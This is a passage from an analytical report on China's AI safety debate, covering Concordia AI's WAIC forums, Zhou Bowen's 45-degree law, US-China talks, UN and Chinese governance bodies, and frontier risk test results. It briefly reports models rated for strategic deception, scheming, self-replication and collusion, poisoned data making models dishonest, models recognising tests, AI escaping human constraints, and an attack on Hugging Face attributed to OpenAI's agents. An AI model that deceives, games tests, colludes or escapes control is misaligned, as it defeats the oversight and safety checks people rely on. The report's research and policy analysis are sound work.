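If one unit of spending buys *a* points of progress in capability or *b* points in safety, and safety gets *s* of every 100 units, then capability and safety progress equally when *a*(100 − *s*) = *bs*, so *s* = 100*a*/(*a* + *b*). The table applies this formula to the two proposals and to an equal split.

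| Proposal | Safety | Capability | Progress that a unit spent on safety must buy for the two to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang Ya-Qin | 10 | 90 | 9 times as much as a unit spent on capability |
| Ji Weidong | 33 | 67 | Twice as much |
| Equal split | 50 | 50 | The same amount |

If safety research were slower than capability research, even half the budget would be too little. Nobody knows the values of *a* and *b*, because safety and capability have no common unit. Some research also counts as both. For example, a better method for making a model follow instructions makes it more useful and usually easier to control. A budget share is cruder than the 45-degree law, but an auditor can check it.

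### Practice first or agreement first?

The speakers on international cooperation disagreed mainly about where to begin. There is an obvious objection to each of their plans, though Concordia AI doesn't record anyone raising one.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted "safety in parallel" before "safety by agreement". Each country would improve its own practice while Chinese and American policy and technical experts exchanged ideas. He thought national leaders might find it hard to agree right away, and that these exchanges could help prepare for a later agreement.

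Competition can discourage countries from adopting safety measures. In an invented example, a safety measure sets a country back 3 points through delay but prevents 2 points of harm at home and 2 points abroad. If two countries both adopt it, each gains 1 point (2 + 2 − 3). If only one adopts it, that country loses 1 point and its rival gains 2. Each therefore has a reason to leave the measure to the other, and sharing information won't change that, so they need an agreement that both will adopt it.

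But if the measure prevents 4 points of harm at home, each country gains by adopting it whatever the other does, so Sheehan's approach works without a treaty. Many safety measures are probably like this, since a Chinese model that helped a terrorist make a weapon would endanger people in China too. Measures that would greatly slow a leading developer, such as holding back a model for a year, are harder cases. Even for these, negotiators would need experts to settle what counts as a dangerous model and how to check for one.

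Duncan Cass-Beggs, of the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada, wanted governments to start on a treaty. His institute had just published its "Framework Convention for Global AI Challenges", which aims to realise and share the benefits of AI, reduce its global risks, and include all countries in decisions about it. In a framework convention, countries first agree on principles and a procedure, then add protocols with concrete duties. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained few obligations, but two years later the Montreal Protocol limited ozone-depleting chemicals.

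Climate change is a discouraging precedent, because global emissions kept rising for decades after countries adopted a framework convention in 1992. AI is changing much faster than the climate, and Cass-Beggs himself warned that people were probably underestimating its pace. But his proposal would let governments start before they have settled the details and add a protocol when the technology surprises them. They could also negotiate the first protocol alongside the convention.

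American opposition is a bigger obstacle than speed. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of AI in November 2026 while Xi called for cooperation on safety. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%, according to UN figures that Tanner and colleagues cite. A convention without the United States would therefore not cover most of the systems it was meant for.

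Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed international safety standards, with a system of international reporting to encourage countries to adopt them. For example, the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that combats money laundering, reviews how well countries meet its standards and names those that fall short. Banks elsewhere then treat those countries with more caution. Trager didn't think every part of AI governance needed international rules, and he expected several institutions to share the work.

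AI would be harder to review than banking, because reviewers can read a country's banking laws but can't easily find an unreleased model in a company's data centre. Governments will also want to keep military systems secret. Under Trager's system, reviewers could get around part of this by asking about procedures, such as whether an independent tester had examined a model before release. So far there is little political support. The G7, a group of large advanced economies, updated its voluntary reporting framework for AI developers in May 2026, but its leaders left the framework out of the texts they adopted at their June summit.

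The three plans are compatible. Sheehan's experts could draft the standards that Trager wanted, and governments could later turn those standards into a protocol under Cass-Beggs's convention.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of Carnegie, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua discussed the official US-China dialogue on AI in a fireside chat. At its first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024, American officials had raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while Chinese officials had protested against American restrictions on technology. Cuéllar and Xue acknowledged that the two governments may have expected different things from the dialogue.

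Cuéllar argued that both countries would gain from sharing good practice on safety and testing. In his talk, he had said that rapid growth in computing power made the recent changes in AI permanent, and that cooperation shouldn't involve only states. Xue wanted China to have a place in global discussions and promised that China would include others in its own initiatives. In his talk, he had recommended more safety research, self-regulation by industry and "agile governance", which means revising rules often as the technology changes. Cuéllar, Xue and Sheehan all valued expert meetings outside government channels.

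In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise was narrow, there was no way to check it, and neither side had to give up anything it was known to be planning.

The official dialogue then lapsed until 2026. Trump and Xi discussed AI at a summit in May, and the September talks that followed were the first on AI under the Trump administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that officials held them as part of trade consultations. Later that month the two leaders agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House promised that a new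 "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

The commentary by 玉渊谭天 lists what the two sides still had to settle about using the channel: which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a government that fails to report. 玉渊谭天 also spoke to Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that California could build trust with China first while Washington moved slowly. That would fit Cuéllar's advice to look beyond national governments.

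On 24 November, Gilad Abiri suggested in Caixin that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. The article still described the November meeting as upcoming, and it is unclear whether it took place.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers much more than nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain. Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major" military actions, and the second phrase would leave out a drone choosing a single target. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained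 how the understanding would work.

The difference over expectations remains too. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced AI chips. Sheehan recommended starting with slow expert work, but since 2024 leaders have announced agreements first and left the definitions for later, so that work is still to come.

### The United Nations and China's new organisation

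Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences defended red lines for AI and warned about systems that change themselves. In the long term, he hoped for "harmonious symbiosis", a society in which humans and AI adapt to each other. In the nearer term, he wanted the UN to create a central AI office similar to the EU's. This was an ambitious request because the EU's office has a binding law to enforce, which the UN lacks. Trager thought the UN's role lay in development, standards and responsible digitisation. Solaiman thought the UN could build trust by bringing experts together across borders, and asked for more attention to the history and culture of different regions.

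The UN has chosen advice and discussion over enforcement. It set up a 40-member scientific panel, with Bengio as one of its two chairs, which presented its first report in Geneva in July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel found that reliable ways of controlling AI agents were lagging behind the agents' abilities. The chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared that doing so would politicise the evidence.

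All 193 member states could discuss the report at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, on 6 and 7 July. In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack skills and equipment. Most other groups put safety first. A second dialogue will follow in New York in May 2027, but the UN has not yet authorised a third.

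China has meanwhile built its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed at WAIC in 2025. A year later, 29 countries from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed the founding agreement, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). The headquarters will be in Shanghai. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

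The organisation partly fulfils Xue's promise to include others in Chinese initiatives. It is less clearly a safety body, since Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation and Schaefer describes it as a deliberate counterweight to Western-led groups. She also notes that China's earlier organisations for governing technology have had little success, and she wants to see a broader range of members before she is convinced that this one will do better. The United States is gathering partners separately. At a June 2026 summit on chip and AI supply chains, it and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of AI growth.

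## What place does the forum have in China's debate on AI safety?

Safety and governance took up a small but growing part of the World AI Conference in 2024. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on these subjects out of 107 (14%), compared with 10 out of 133 (8%) in 2023. Part of the increase in share came from the conference having fewer forums overall, since 15 would have been 11% of the 2023 total. The number barely rose in 2025, when Concordia AI counted 16. The count doesn't separate forums on severe risks from those on governance in general.

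Concordia AI's forum was thus one of several. Tsinghua University's forum the day before included Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Yao proposed pursuing "provably safe AGI" at the 2024 conference, a goal close to Dawn Song's. At China's other big technology conferences that year, two of the World Internet Conference's four AI forums were about safety or governance, as were none of the seven at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing.

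### Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law

Zhou Bowen presented his 45-degree law, an idea later put into practice, at WAIC's plenary session on 4 July and repeated it the next day when he closed Concordia AI's forum. According to Concordia AI, he expected the risks of malicious use, loss of control and damage to society as a whole to grow as AI approached what he called "SuperAI". He wanted countries to share safety technology and developers to balance their investment in safety and capability.

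The law's name comes from a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical one. A developer that improves both equally moves along a line at 45 degrees. Zhou allowed short-term departures from the line, but he objected to staying below it for long, because danger builds up, or above it for long, because that holds back research and industry. Because the law limits caution as well as haste, it is easier to reconcile with a government that wants rapid growth.

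But Zhou set no limit on how long a departure may last. A better year can make up for a bad one when the harm is fraud or bias, but not when it is a permanent loss of control, so even a brief period below the line could be too long.

Zhou proposed a three-stage "ladder" for raising safety. He modelled it on the ladder of causation, which the American computer scientist Judea Pearl used to distinguish three kinds of question about cause and effect.

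| Pearl's question | Zhou's stage | What developers do |
|---|---|---|
| What tends to go together? | Approximate alignment | Train a model on human examples and ratings until its answers usually match what people want |
| What happens if we change something? | Intervention | Alter parts of the model to find out what causes its behaviour, and correct it |
| What would have happened otherwise? | Reflection | Build a model that weighs the effects of its own actions before it takes them |

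Most methods in use in 2024 belonged to approximate alignment. Song's activation steering is an example of intervention. In his closing address, Zhou recommended techniques such as value-based training and counterfactual reasoning, which were meant to make reflection possible. A drawback of reflection is that a model that can better foresee the effects of its actions can also better foresee what its testers will do.

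In December 2024 Zhou, his colleague Wang Yingchun and two other researchers developed the idea in a position paper, *Towards AI-45° Law*. They added five levels of trustworthiness, which rise from perception through reasoning, decision-making and autonomy to collaboration. The paper set out a research programme rather than results, and much of the work remains to be done. *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (龙 and 王, 2026) reports on a forum that Zhou's laboratory ran in July 2026. Xiong Hui of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (Guangzhou) said there that most safety work still relied on outside rules and penalties, and that systems mathematically unable to do harm, or with no wish to, were a long way off.

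### The risk framework and its tests

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI made the law more concrete in July 2025 with the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, a guide for developers of general-purpose models. It covers how to identify, measure, reduce and oversee risks. Each risk has two thresholds, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. Below the yellow line, a developer can release a model and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, it should add safeguards and restrict the release. Beyond the red line, it should stop developing or deploying the model.

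The laboratory, with help from Concordia AI's technical staff, then tested 18 leading models in seven risk areas. For each danger, the testers asked where the model would run, who or what would cause the harm, and which ability would make it possible. No model crossed a red line, but results below that level varied.

| Risk area | Result |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
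| Uncontrolled AI research by AI systems | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most models were in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most models were in the green zone, some reasoning models in the yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most models were in the yellow zone |
| Biological and chemical risks | The testers couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models |
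| Collusion between AI systems | No overall zone in the testers' summary |

The entry on biology and chemistry is the least reassuring, because the testers needed a more detailed account of how an attacker might use a model before they could rate it with confidence. The green results also depend on the quality of the tests, since a more skilful tester might have drawn out a dangerous ability.

A 2026 update added harder cyberattack scenarios and looked at agents that extend their own memory and tools, and so can change after passing a test. The testers also found that false material making up 1% to 5% of the data could be enough to make a model dishonest on unrelated subjects.

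Concordia AI runs a separate Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tracks models over time. Its risk index reflects both a model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards. The first report, on the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers. Over the previous year, the highest index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. This measure records the highest index so far, so it cannot fall even if most models become safer. The indices of three Chinese model families, DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax, rose early and then declined in some areas, while those of GPT and Claude stayed low.

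The results for 2026 are worse. After mixed findings in May, Concordia AI announced in August that risk indices had risen "severalfold" and that several models had crossed a key threshold. It had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes to the tests may account for some of the rise. The new version covers more than 80 models from 16 companies and adds harmful manipulation to the list of risks, according to *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速* (2026), a report in the state-run business newspaper 经济参考报. If safety had kept pace with capability, the indices should have stayed roughly level, so the industry is below Zhou's line by Concordia AI's own measure.

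### Could anyone check the law?

An angle on a graph depends on the scale of the axes. Doubling the length of the vertical axis would make a developer moving at 45 degrees appear to move at about 63. Capability also isn't a single quantity. In July 2026 Zhou said that AI's success rate on programming tasks had risen from about 5% to 88% in a year, while the best models still completed only 3% of scientific discovery tasks from start to finish, almost the same as 18 months earlier. Safety research that matched progress in science would have fallen far behind progress in programming.

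For misuse, there is a way to give both axes the same unit. Let *c* be the share of attempts at a harmful task that succeed once an attacker has got past the safeguards, and *p* the share of attempts that get past them. The risk per attempt is then *c* × *p*. In this invented example, it stays at 2%:

| Success once past the safeguards (*c*) | Attempts that get past them (*p*) | Risk per attempt |
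|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 2% |
| 10% | 20% | 2% |
| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 40% | 5% | 2% |

Each time capability doubles, the safeguards must let through half as many attempts. Plotting doublings in *c* against halvings in *p* gives a line at exactly 45 degrees, which an outside tester could check. The standard is demanding because a company must remove half of its remaining failures each time, and the last ones are usually the hardest. It also ignores the number of attackers, so total harm still rises tenfold if ten times as many people try.

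This calculation is of little use for loss of control, because testers can't count attempts at something that may happen only once, and a model that recognises a test can distort the figures. Zhou's own answer, proposed at WAIC in 2025, was a scale for AGI from L1 to L5, with safety standards for each level. A system at L4, which he called "Architect", would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, and he wanted it to be able to reflect on its own development. Auditors can't apply such a rule yet because there is no agreed test for reflection. The scale would also replace the ratio with a set of thresholds, which Yoshua Bengio had asked for at the forum.

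### What the government did next

Chinese authorities took several steps on AI safety in the months and years after the forum:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 8 July 2024 | Shanghai sets up an AI Safety and Governance Laboratory |
| 15–18 July 2024 | The Communist Party's Third Plenum calls for "oversight systems to ensure the safety of AI" |
| 3 September 2024 | Beijing sets up an Institute for AI Safety and Governance |
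| 9 September 2024 | TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, publishes an AI Safety Governance Framework |
| December 2024 | Seventeen companies adopt voluntary safety commitments |
| February 2025 | The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launches in Paris |
| July 2025 | WAIC holds its first plenary on safety |
| September 2026 | TC260's framework reaches version 3.0 |

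These events followed the forum, but their timing is poor evidence that it caused them. Shanghai opened its laboratory three days later, so officials must have planned it beforehand, and Zhuang Mudi's promises at the forum probably reflected those plans. The Party prepares plenum decisions over many months. TC260 had already mentioned self-replication and deception as long-term risks in a February 2024 technical document.

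Shared personnel are a better explanation. Zeng Yi became head of the Beijing institute and Wei Kai its deputy director, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. Wang Yingchun's research centre was one of the two partners in the Shanghai laboratory. Xue Lan became one of CnAISDA's leading figures. The forum had brought together people who were already advising the authorities, and they continued to do so through other channels.

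The Third Plenum, a meeting the Party holds about once every five years to set domestic policy, mattered most. It placed AI safety alongside cybersecurity, biological security and natural disasters. The official English translation used "safety" for *anquan*, which some earlier documents had translated as "security".

TC260's first framework covered the misuse of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the possibility of AI becoming uncontrollable. But few of its technical measures dealt with those dangers. It was more useful on general subjects such as tracking safety incidents and making models easier to explain.

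Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI were among the companies that initially committed to maintaining safety teams, testing their models and supporting research on frontier safety. By July 2025, five more had joined. The new text of the commitments added risks from abuse in "high-risk scenarios" but dropped references to agents and to AI in robots. A website lists 43 common practices for meeting the commitments, though Concordia AI found the descriptions too generic to show what any one company does.

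CnAISDA presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a network of existing bodies, centred on Tsinghua, that exists mainly to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't test models itself, although members such as CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory do.

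CnAISDA organised the WAIC safety plenary in July 2025. At the plenary, Huo Fupeng, an official of China's planning agency, publicly confirmed for the first time that CnAISDA had government support. He also praised the 45-degree law as a leading example of Chinese thinking on frontier safety. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials.

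### Concordia AI's later forums

Concordia AI held an AI Safety and Governance Forum at WAIC in July 2025. It also helped run a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination, with partners including Carnegie, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and two Tsinghua institutes. Bengio had called for early warning the year before, and the workshop also considered what governments should do after a warning.

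By 19 July 2026 this concern was on the public programme, and the event had become the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (王 and 高, 2026) lists its three themes as risk monitoring, loss of control and emergency management for agents, and risk management worldwide. The 2024 forum had organised its sessions by type of work, such as research and testing, but in 2026 the organisers built one around a particular danger, loss of control. More than 20 experts took part, including some from leading AI companies in China and abroad, which had been largely missing in 2024.

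Concordia AI and its partners released five publications, including a draft report on emergency response to frontier AI risks. Bengio, Zhou, Xue and Wei returned, and Bengio said that safeguards might still be improving more slowly than AI's abilities. Du Yuejin of Zhejiang University argued that regulators had to look beyond the model, because an agent also depends on data, tools, permissions and business processes, and a fault in any of them can spread. In 2024 the testing panel had mostly discussed how to examine a model. Two years later 经济参考报 reported that experts thought a single test before release was no longer enough for agents.

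The rest of the conference moved in the same direction. Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Sixth Tone that he had seen more discussion of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Tsinghua AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026) reports that CnAISDA held a closed evening meeting on that subject.

### How much does the safety talk mean?

There are good reasons to doubt that these events reflect official priorities. Concordia AI's guest list was selective, and so was its review of Chinese expert opinion in 2024, which deliberately covered only people who had expressed concern about severe risks. One state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority. Singer and colleagues think that Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions, and that economic growth has been the leadership's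 more immediate aim. A few weeks after speaking at the forum, Matt Sheehan judged in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* (2024) that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but was still tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress.

China's binding rules support the sceptics' view. Developers of public chatbots must register them with the government and give regulators access to the model before its release. By the end of 2024, 302 systems had registered. The tests mainly cover political content, discrimination and commercial violations. Catastrophic dangers appeared instead in voluntary commitments and in TC260's framework, which isn't a formal standard.

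Concern about severe risks has nevertheless spread well beyond Concordia AI's guests. In June 2024 the head of Baichuan, a Chinese AI company, compared AGI to nuclear bombs in its potential to cause human extinction. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. At WAIC that July, he made his first public comments on the subject, warning that self-improving AI could exceed human control.

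The strongest evidence against the sceptical reading is *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the challenges of governing AI worldwide, published in November 2026 in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*. Its author, Qing Yuan, wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, they might develop goals that people never intended and even threaten human survival. *Qiushi*'s website reissued the passage eleven days later. According to "Trump on superintelligence", a LessWrong post from that month, Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

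The essay also shows why motives are hard to separate, since a sincere warning can also be useful against a rival. Qing Yuan spent far more space on unequal access to AI and rivalry between states, and criticised unilateral export controls, evidently meaning those of the United States. In July, Zhong Yan had cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in a commentary on the *Qiushi* website, arguing that America's market-led policy neglects safety.

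Qing Yuan wanted firm red lines, monitoring and emergency response, but advised countries to start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and public health. In the essay, Qing Yuan proposed no new duty for Chinese developers. The registration system would be an obvious place for one, since regulators can already keep a chatbot off the market until it passes their tests.
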